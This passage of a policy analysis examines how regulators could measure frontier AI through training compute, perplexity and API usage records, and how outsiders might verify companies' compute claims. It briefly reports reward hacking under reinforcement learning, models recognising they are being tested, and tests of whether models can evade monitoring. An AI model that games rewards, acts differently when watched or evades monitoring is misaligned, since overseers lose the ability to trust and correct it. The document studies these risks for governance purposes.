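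The dispute is partly about what the figure is for. The JRC paper treats it as a way to predict what one model can do, whereas Casper and colleagues are concerned with how companies will behave once the figure has consequences. The aim of predicting what a model can do favours leaving out discarded versions, since an abandoned run adds little to the version that is kept.

The teacher model's training is harder to account for. Erben and colleagues leave it out because nobody can establish how much of it went into the quality of the data, which doesn't mean the contribution is small. As with DeepSeek's $6 million figure, the omission most understates the totals for the models that benefit most from a teacher. But if the training were counted in full, even a tiny model that learned from Larkfield's teacher would be over the EU threshold, because that teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

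Everyone counts later training, but reports may omit small amounts of it. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. The JRC paper would not require detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the compute, unless the regulator asks. Its own example shows the risk of such omissions. For Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama, one round of training on answers graded by another AI model took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ used for the original model. That round raised the average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

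The gap is widest when a company combines models. Suppose it merges ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The JRC paper's default method counts only the largest component, giving 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the combined parameters, giving 10²⁶ FLOP.

### From compute to danger

Even if a company follows one rule and measures everything correctly, its training-compute figure describes the effort that went into training, while a regulator wants to know how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter depends on a loose link between compute and capability, and another between capability and risk. The first link has solid evidence. Erben and colleagues show that, across 231 language models, those with more training compute tended to predict text better.

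The alternatives also have drawbacks. A threshold in dollars would need constant adjustment, because the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, and companies would argue over whether to include salaries. Capability tests measure something closer to what matters, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and say governments should be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value.

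In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and thought that 10²⁵ would include too many older ones. But in late 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so that threshold would have missed them. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

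McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation. A rough comparison with Llama 3.1 405B shows the size of the effect. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, and two more years of growth at that rate from Llama's figure would give 6 to 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, less than three times Llama's figure, yet they are far more capable than Llama.

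This comparison is between different companies, and Anthropic's largest models may be well above the line. The statement is also self-reported, and it flatters Anthropic by implying that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. If that is correct, the figure may exclude the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models, and Casper and colleagues would calculate a higher number.

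Reinforcement learning is another reason models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

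Training compute includes the operations used in reinforcement learning, but an operation used there may add much more capability, or much less, than one used in the first stage. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's compute for later training, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues warned that thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing old base models and improved them with little extra compute, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI has since published data suggesting that something similar had been happening. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the first stage of training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became much more capable. The data do not show how much compute the later stages used, so the improvement may have taken a lot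 of it.

The total excludes all compute used after training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have to process about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. At the 9 trillion tokens a month in Larkfield's June report, this would take just over five months.

Some of the compute used to run a model adds capability. A user can have the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best one. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a model could be far below every current threshold and still matter. Erben and colleagues reply that customers decide how much to spend on running a model, so this is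 outside the scope of a threshold for developers. That is a reasonable division of responsibility, but the training figure is the same whether a customer asks once or can afford a thousand attempts, even though the second customer may get much more out of the model.

### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI measures perplexity on text the model has not seen and reports its logarithm, the same quantity as the pre-training loss in Kaplan's figures.

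GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 40 percent. Pachocki associates this seemingly small step with the ability to reason productively through intermediate steps. He reports that OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

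Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, again describes perplexity as a measure to use alongside other evaluations.

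One objection to compute figures is that they miss improvements in algorithms, which perplexity captures. If a better algorithm produces a stronger base model from the same number of operations, the compute figure stays the same but the perplexity falls. This difference will matter more as AI systems do more of the work of improving algorithms.

Perplexity reflects reinforcement learning less well than a compute total, which at least includes the operations used for it. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. He also noted that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different test data. OpenAI measures its models on a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders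 do not have that code and cannot reproduce the score, so for a regulator it would be another self-report.

Kaplan's reply of 4 December focused on reinforcement learning. Besides comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, he showed that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. A limit on loss would not have distinguished between the models within each of these groups.

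He also warned, according to IT之家, that a limit on loss would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the pre-trained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A rule that favoured small base models with heavy reinforcement learning might therefore make misalignment worse. Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

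His evidence is strong against using loss as the only limit, which Pachocki had not proposed, but weaker against using it as one measure among several. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors, and 机器之心 reports that it also scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A large drop in loss may therefore still be a useful warning, even though a constant loss is not reassuring.

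Kaplan would rather combine capability tests on finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. He also suggested placing outside auditors inside the companies and having developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

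## What can API sales records show?

Training-compute figures don't cover how customers use a model after training. The evidence of that use is in the provider's billing logs, which record each request. Larkfield's logs, for example, contain a record for the policyholder's question that cost the insurer 3.6 cents.

### One line of a bill

| Field | Entry | What a regulator could infer | What stays unknown |
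|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The insurer | Who pays, and usually the industry and country | Who asked the question |
| Model | Larkfield's spring model | Which capabilities the customer could reach | What the customer did with them |
| Input tokens | 2,000 | A long request, probably with documents attached | What the documents contain |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | Roughly how much text the model generated | Whether the answer was any use |
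| Price | 3.6 cents | Revenue, and any discount | Whether the request was harmful |
| Time | 14:05 on 9 June | Growth, daily rhythms, sudden jumps | Whether a person or a program sent it |

A regulator who knew only the dollar amount of a request could not work out how many tokens it used, because prices vary by model and some input is discounted. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives prices for three models released together. The largest, Sol, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the smallest, Luna, costs $1 and $6. The insurer's request would cost 7 cents on Sol and 1.4 cents on Luna. OpenAI also takes 90 percent off input that its system has kept from a recent request. If 1,500 of the insurer's input tokens were a policy document it had just sent, the Sol price would drop to 6.3 cents.

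Adding up the records gives a rough idea of how widely customers use a model. Larkfield's 40,000 customers spent an average of $1,575 each in June. But the number of people behind each account can vary widely. The insurer has one account but may have a million policyholders, while a bank might open a separate account for every department. The EU's presumption based on 10,000 business users would have the same problem if the Commission counted accounts.

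Accounts are easy to sort by industry when the customer is an insurer, but harder when it is a software firm that sells a hiring tool to hospitals, because the bill shows only the software firm. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments also ask what requests are intended for, such as therapy or screening CVs. They also suggest asking how often applications let a model use tools such as a web browser, which gives some idea of how far the model can act by itself. They note that application developers usually hold this information, so a regulator might have to ask the software firm as well as Larkfield.

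Growth is easy to calculate from the time field but harder to interpret. A jump in tokens could mean that existing customers have moved from chat to agents, which generate a lot of text as they work through long tasks, even if no new firm has started using AI. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, as of June the company's coding agent Codex generated 64 percent of the output tokens that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

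### The 24,000 accounts

Anthropic itself carried out the best-documented search for unusual buyers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying capabilities from its Claude models by collecting Claude's answers to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies went through services that resell access.

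That is about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than a busy customer-service chatbot might handle in a day. A regulator who ranked customers by spending would probably have missed these accounts. Anthropic found them by looking for similarities between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Across the campaigns, variations of the same prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times. A detailed sales record could include payment methods and times, but identifying similar prompts requires access to the content of the requests. Anthropic also used IP addresses, other request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other firms to attribute the campaigns to particular companies.

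The US government took up the accusations within months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House warning in April, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such claims. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies advised American developers to improve detection and share intelligence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted.

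Outsiders could confirm much less than this response might suggest. The three accused companies had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations. The advisory officially supports the attribution, but it is not an independent count if the agencies worked from the accusing companies' logs.

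Even the size of the copying is unclear, because Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not the number of tokens, which its logs would show. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had to assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 160 to 400 billion tokens for 16 million exchanges.

Later figures are hard to reconcile. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, about 1.6 million a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed earlier, and nobody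 outside the company can tell which. Anthropic also has a stake in the numbers, since it cited the February findings in support of export controls on chips.

### Published usage studies

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish statistics on what people do with their models. Anthropic first analysed a large share of its business API traffic in September 2025 and found more coding and office work there than in its chat product. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations every day and used software to classify them. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Billing records might show heavier use that day, but they would not show that tax was the reason.

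*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides OpenAI's data on consumer use for download and describes the method. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* presents figures by country as a resource for policymakers and researchers, and reports more than a billion users.

Anyone can check the arithmetic in a published table or compare a country's figure with a survey. Outsiders cannot check the earlier steps, because the company draws the sample, runs the classifier and decides which results to release. The studies also mostly cover work and the economy. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of use on Claude.ai. A table of common tasks is unlikely to show a regulator catastrophic misuse, which would be rare and fall within the other 76 percent.

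### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government took an interest in an AI company's customers before the company sold to them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 and that the government had approved each by name, a first for an American frontier model. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it had limited the preview at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part.

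These accounts describe different powers, since a government that approves customers' names, rather than just receiving them, controls the sales. The public could confirm that a limited preview existed and what the model cost, but not who the partners were or whether officials turned anyone down. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release in July also followed the administration's approval, which suggests that the administration did control sales.

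Officials could look into all 20 customers, which they could not do with Larkfield's 40,000. The list alone would not show how much each partner used the model or for what. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that the partners got access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. If so, Amazon could check OpenAI's list against its own accounts.

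### Use that the sales figures miss

The largest gap in API sales records may be the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing values this use at the prices customers pay. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

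Anthropic must have measured its internal use in order to price it. A regulator could therefore ask the company to report internal use in the same units as customer use, and the company would have little basis for calling this impractical.

Sales through other firms are a different problem, because the records exist but are split among several companies. Anthropic's usage studies cover only the API traffic it receives directly, not what customers buy through cloud companies. The resellers in the February case spread their traffic across both channels, so each company would have seen only part of the pattern. A regulator could combine records from all of them, which no single provider can do without its competitors' help.

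The account holder may also be passing requests along for somebody else. Anthropic found that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests over ten days. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers, and they believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. In a case like this, the name on the account is false and the real buyer is a competitor.

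The developer's records do not cover downloadable models. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting such a model still handles the usage data, so a regulator could ask the host for it. If people run the model on their own machines, there is no central record to collect. Ansari likewise treats use on private hardware as a limit on oversight through commercial providers.

Sales records don't show how much people use free or flat-fee products. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week may pay the same subscription as someone who runs coding tasks every day. Providers still count the tokens these users consume, so a reporting rule would need to require usage data, not just sales data, to include them.

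Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Billing records still show how many tokens these customers used, but an investigator cannot later read the content. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked users got around its controls.

### Why tokens and dollars mislead

Models differ in how much they can do per token. On ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while generating about a third as many output tokens. If that ratio held in real use, a trillion output tokens from Sol would represent as much of this work as about three trillion from Mythos Preview. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so two companies can bill the same text as different numbers of tokens.

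The same problem arises within one company when it improves its model. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman claims Sol is 54 percent more token-efficient on coding tasks done by agents. If he means 54 percent more work per token, a customer who switches to Sol needs about 35 percent fewer tokens for the same work. A regulator tracking total tokens would see this as a drop in use.

Converting tokens to compute also requires the model's active parameter count. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses ten times as much compute per token as one with 50 billion. Few developers publish this count, but a regulator could require them to report it alongside the number of tokens.

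Some evidence suggests that token use rises with the value of the work. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. But the exceptions are large. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. These counts also don't account for which model answered. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) says of OpenAI's data that output tokens can indicate work involving AI but are not the same as finished work or economic value.

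Revenue also depends on price. OpenAI describes Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, as performing about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. A customer who switched would pay half as much for about the same capability.

The bigger problem with revenue is that harmful use can cost very little. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a customer of a reseller drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The work had both medical and potentially harmful uses. Drafting the application took about an hour, which would have been negligible in a revenue report. In another case, a network of dating apps used Claude to impersonate people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Sales data would clearly show that volume, but a popular and honest companion app would also show high volume. Reading the messages might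 not have distinguished the two either, because the instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play.

### Audited revenue, unaudited tokens

One advantage of revenue over token counts is that companies that sell shares to the American public must file externally audited annual accounts and face legal liability for material misstatements. No comparable rule requires an audit of token counts.

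Not every number in a filing is audited. Rai reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Auditors normally examine full years and give quarterly figures a lighter review at most. The value of internal Claude use is even further from an audited figure, because it is the company's own measure and no money changes hands. Investors can still sue over misleading figures in a filing, so even the unaudited ones deserve more trust than figures in a blog post.

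Audited revenue also only loosely limits the possible token count. Larkfield's reported revenue of $63 million matches its totals of 6 trillion input tokens at $3 per million ($18 million) and 3 trillion output tokens at $15 per million ($45 million). But 11 trillion input tokens and 2 trillion output tokens would also bring in $63 million. At those prices, that revenue could come from as few as 4.2 trillion tokens, if all were output, or as many as 21 trillion, if all were input. Discounts would widen the range.

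Auditors also look for errors big enough to matter to investors. The customer whose spending jumped from $2,000 to $400,000 accounts for 0.6 percent of Larkfield's revenue in June and about 0.05 percent over a year. An auditor could reasonably skip that account, though a safety regulator would want to know about it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Stein and colleagues warn that people expect their use of AI to be private and may put personal details in their requests. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

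Anthropic investigated traffic that Chinese companies had relayed to Claude and found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, as well as working credentials for a Russian government database. A regulator with full logs from every provider would hold a large amount of such material, and foreign intelligence services would have strong reason to try to steal it.

The usual reply is to aggregate the data, releasing totals for groups instead of individual records. In its report on the Signals data, OpenAI writes, "We share patterns, not people." The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest this as a model for figures on AI use.

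Aggregating sales data also addresses part of the objection about trade secrets. Companies already publish some figures by country or task, so they can hardly claim that all such figures are too sensitive to share. Customer names and negotiated discounts are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to win business. Stein and colleagues think publishing some market data could encourage useful competition. They also caution that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety.

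Aggregation works for trends and sector totals, but not for finding one unusual buyer. As a compromise, companies could report each account separately under a code and reveal the name only if the regulator opens an inquiry. The regulator would then see the jump to $400,000 without knowing whose it was. But if every provider assigned its own codes, nobody could link a buyer's accounts across companies. Shared codes would allow that, but they would also make it easier to work out who the customers are.

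## Can anyone outside the company check the figures?

Outsiders can catch a compute figure that is badly wrong, but catching one that an AI company has carefully falsified takes much deeper access to its records than any regulator now has. Checking whether a declared figure is right is also a separate task from finding out whether the company did anything it didn't declare. An auditor could read every log from Larkfield's declared run of 160,000 chip-weeks and still not know what the company's chips did in the 80,000 chip-weeks missing from its account.

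Governments have so far done little to check these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Samar Ansari published in April 2026, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported compute. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers, and Ansari points out that this approach includes no way to verify compliance if a developer stops cooperating. Ansari credits the lapsed US executive order with showing that companies and cloud providers can file compute reports, but nobody tested how accurate those reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

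Ansari also rated the readiness of 20 technical mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The highest ratings went to mechanisms that use records cloud companies already keep, and the lowest went to those that a treaty between rival states would need most.

### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare the company's two estimates of the compute used in a training run, one based on its chips and the other on the model's parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the company has broken the reporting rules. Estimates made honestly can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator has to allow for some difference.

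A tenfold tolerance is loose, however. Suppose Larkfield's hardware estimate is 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its parameter estimate is 4 × 10²⁵. They differ by less than fivefold, so they pass. Yet only one is above the EU threshold, and at least one must be outside the Commission's 30 percent margin. Erben and colleagues also suggest asking for the inputs behind each estimate. Here the inputs would be far more useful than the ratio, since they would reveal a wrong number format or a mistaken parameter count.

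Electricity use gives a third estimate of Larkfield's compute. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 0.7 kilowatts (an invented figure). If the meter shows 18.8 million kilowatt-hours for the sixteen weeks, the chips ran for about 27 million GPU-hours, which matches Larkfield's records. This is better evidence than another number from Larkfield because it comes from the electricity company's own meter and bills. The check needs a measured figure, though, and providers that don't know their energy use may calculate it from compute.

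A meter reading shows roughly how long the chips ran, but is a weaker guide to how much useful work they did. At 40 percent utilisation, Larkfield's run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Larkfield had reported 0.8 × 10²⁵, its electricity use would imply utilisation of about 27 percent, which is within the normal range of 20 to 60 percent, so the meter reading alone would not expose the error. A detailed power record might help, because a chip waiting for data draws less power than a busy one. But climate simulations and financial models also use large clusters, and Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power-based methods mistake other work for AI training.

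Cloud companies' records are more informative. Many AI developers rent their chips from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which track each customer's usage for billing. Erben and colleagues propose that a regulator use these records to determine what kind of work a customer was doing and how much of it.

The hardware a customer rents often indicates the kind of work it is doing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips, joined by a fast network, for weeks at a time is probably training a large model. Software can make finer distinctions. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips' memory was. The customers in that setting had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who did.

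To check how much computation a developer used, the regulator can rely on the "compute accounting" from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which puts an upper limit on the computation a customer could have used for training. If a developer declares 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit is 0.9 × 10²⁵, the regulator need not worry about that cluster.

Ansari rates billing records as usable now, and Erben and colleagues agree that this is technically feasible. The legal side is harder because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to apply EU law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the US. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would mostly help honest developers, but if most developers took part, a refusal would look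 suspicious.

Comparing figures supplied by the company can catch honest mistakes, but Erben and colleagues admit that it cannot detect fraud. If the chip count, utilisation and parameter count all come from Larkfield, they can be perfectly consistent and still all be false. Direct proof would require the regulator, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

Cloud records help detect fraud only if the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google develops frontier models and also runs a cloud business, so a statement from its cloud division about its own models would be another self-report. Erben and colleagues make the same point about developers and cloud companies that are separate but closely integrated. Larkfield owns its chips, and no cloud company has billed it for them. For a developer with its own data centres, the evidence outside its control is mainly electricity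 bills and the chip sellers' sales records.

### Looking for undeclared runs

The search for undeclared runs starts with a list of who could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to make this list, by identifying cloud companies' large customers and by mapping large clusters.

Rules against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, and a similar rule could apply to cloud companies. When a customer rents more than a certain amount of compute, the cloud company would have to find out who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. In a version that Ansari describes, the company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari rates this as achievable in the near term. It is easy to set up at one cloud company, but that company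 can't see what its customers rent elsewhere.

The United States adopted a rule of this type in November 2026, although its purpose is to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to ship chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. A data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation.

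At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is low enough to catch anyone renting the chips for a frontier training run. But the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the US, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. The rule also applies only to Chinese renters, so it would reveal nothing about an undeclared run by an American company.

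A map of clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. Some of the information is public, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A government could add reports from cluster owners, as the American executive order required, and reports from chip sellers about large orders. Satellite and heat images can reveal unreported data centres. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an early open language model. Larkfield's run would use about 170,000 a day, and Larkfield is small. Few organisations own clusters of this size, so the map would have few entries. Erben and colleagues would keep covert monitoring as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is so intrusive.

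A more ambitious proposal, Plan A, would have governments register the chips themselves. Chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that host the chips would all register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Data centres that train AI would also enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Critics called this a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten replies that the US already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories and pharmacies, without making them scarce or expensive.

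The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a check in which a developer would notify its government of a planned training run, and the cloud company would confirm that it had done so before providing access to the chips. A developer could then carry out an undeclared run on rented chips only if the cloud company helped or was negligent. Like the billing records, this check would not cover developers that own their chips.

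Maps and registers show how many chips a company has, but not what it does with them. To find out what happened in Larkfield's missing 80,000 chip-weeks, an outsider would still need internal records or information from someone who worked there.

### Outside estimates

The research group Epoch AI estimates companies' compute without relying on regulatory reports. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They cover the compute each developer uses for research and for running models, whether it owns or rents the chips. A regulator could compare these estimates with what the companies report.

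These estimates are fairly rough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, but says its figures for individual developers are more tentative than Epoch's standard data.

Epoch can be more precise about the whole market. It estimates that the capacity of all AI chips sold to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 90 percent range is 4.2 to 5.1, or about 10 percent either way. This range covers uncertainty about shipments and about which chips are in use, but not about how well the chips perform in practice. When Epoch checked its method by running the model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips, the chips delivered about half the calculated output. If every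 type of chip fell short by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate would still be right, but the estimated total would be about twice the real one.

One company's chip stock is harder to estimate because errors can't cancel out across firms. Suppose an outside group put Larkfield's stock at 30,000 chips, give or take 20 percent. Over sixteen weeks, that uncertainty comes to 96,000 chip-weeks in either direction, which is more than the 80,000 that Larkfield hasn't explained. The group could tell if Larkfield falsely denied owning half its chips, but not whether an 80,000 chip-week run had taken place.

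A new method can also change an estimate substantially. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute came from renting chips abroad. By November, using a new model of Chinese compute, it had lowered this estimate to about a fifth.

Finished models also provide some evidence about the compute used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that Chinese companies trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. Such an analysis can help identify the type of chip, but it would not give a regulator a figure for total compute.

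Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's total compute from its test scores. They think this might suit spot checks on models that companies report as far below the threshold.

Checking reported compute with calculations based on older models looks less reliable now than when the method was proposed in 2025, because a company that has become very efficient would appear to be under-reporting. Outsiders would like to check Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but this method would probably make the statement look false even if it is true.

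Employees could settle many of these questions. EU law protects people from retaliation when they report breaches, and the AI Act applies that protection to breaches of its own rules. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested that whistleblower protections and interviews might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute if penalties were harsh enough. The group still preferred auditors with extensive access inside the company.

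Whistleblowers are likely to be better at exposing undeclared training runs than at exposing wrong figures. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and engineers who wanted those chips for other work will know about it. But an optimistic assumption about utilisation may be in a single spreadsheet that few people have seen.

### An audited account of every GPU-hour

The most detailed current proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have companies account for all their compute, not just individual training runs. It calls for AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable and towards customers and safety research. Competitors and governments would want proof of this shift, so the proposal begins with regular, audited disclosures of where the compute goes.

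The disclosures could be useful even to people who don't want a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to restrict AI development needs them, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, if a rule requires a company to monitor its models, the company could switch the monitoring off on compute that nobody is watching. Lifland gives auditors the same two tasks described above. They have to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and then rule out compute that they can't see.

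In the first of four steps, the company logs every workload in a database, with the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours. For a research job, the entry also lists the owner, the code and the datasets. It links the job to any AI agent that started it, and to any agents or further jobs that it started. At a company where agents launch much of the work, an auditor would need these links to trace a job back to whoever wanted it. For a customer's request, the entry lists the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the exchange for training. The company also keeps the text of the exchange, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

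In the second step, the company sorts and adds up the entries. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one hour on an H100. It then uses AI and human reviewers to decide which work counts as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were broken, in reserve or newly delivered.

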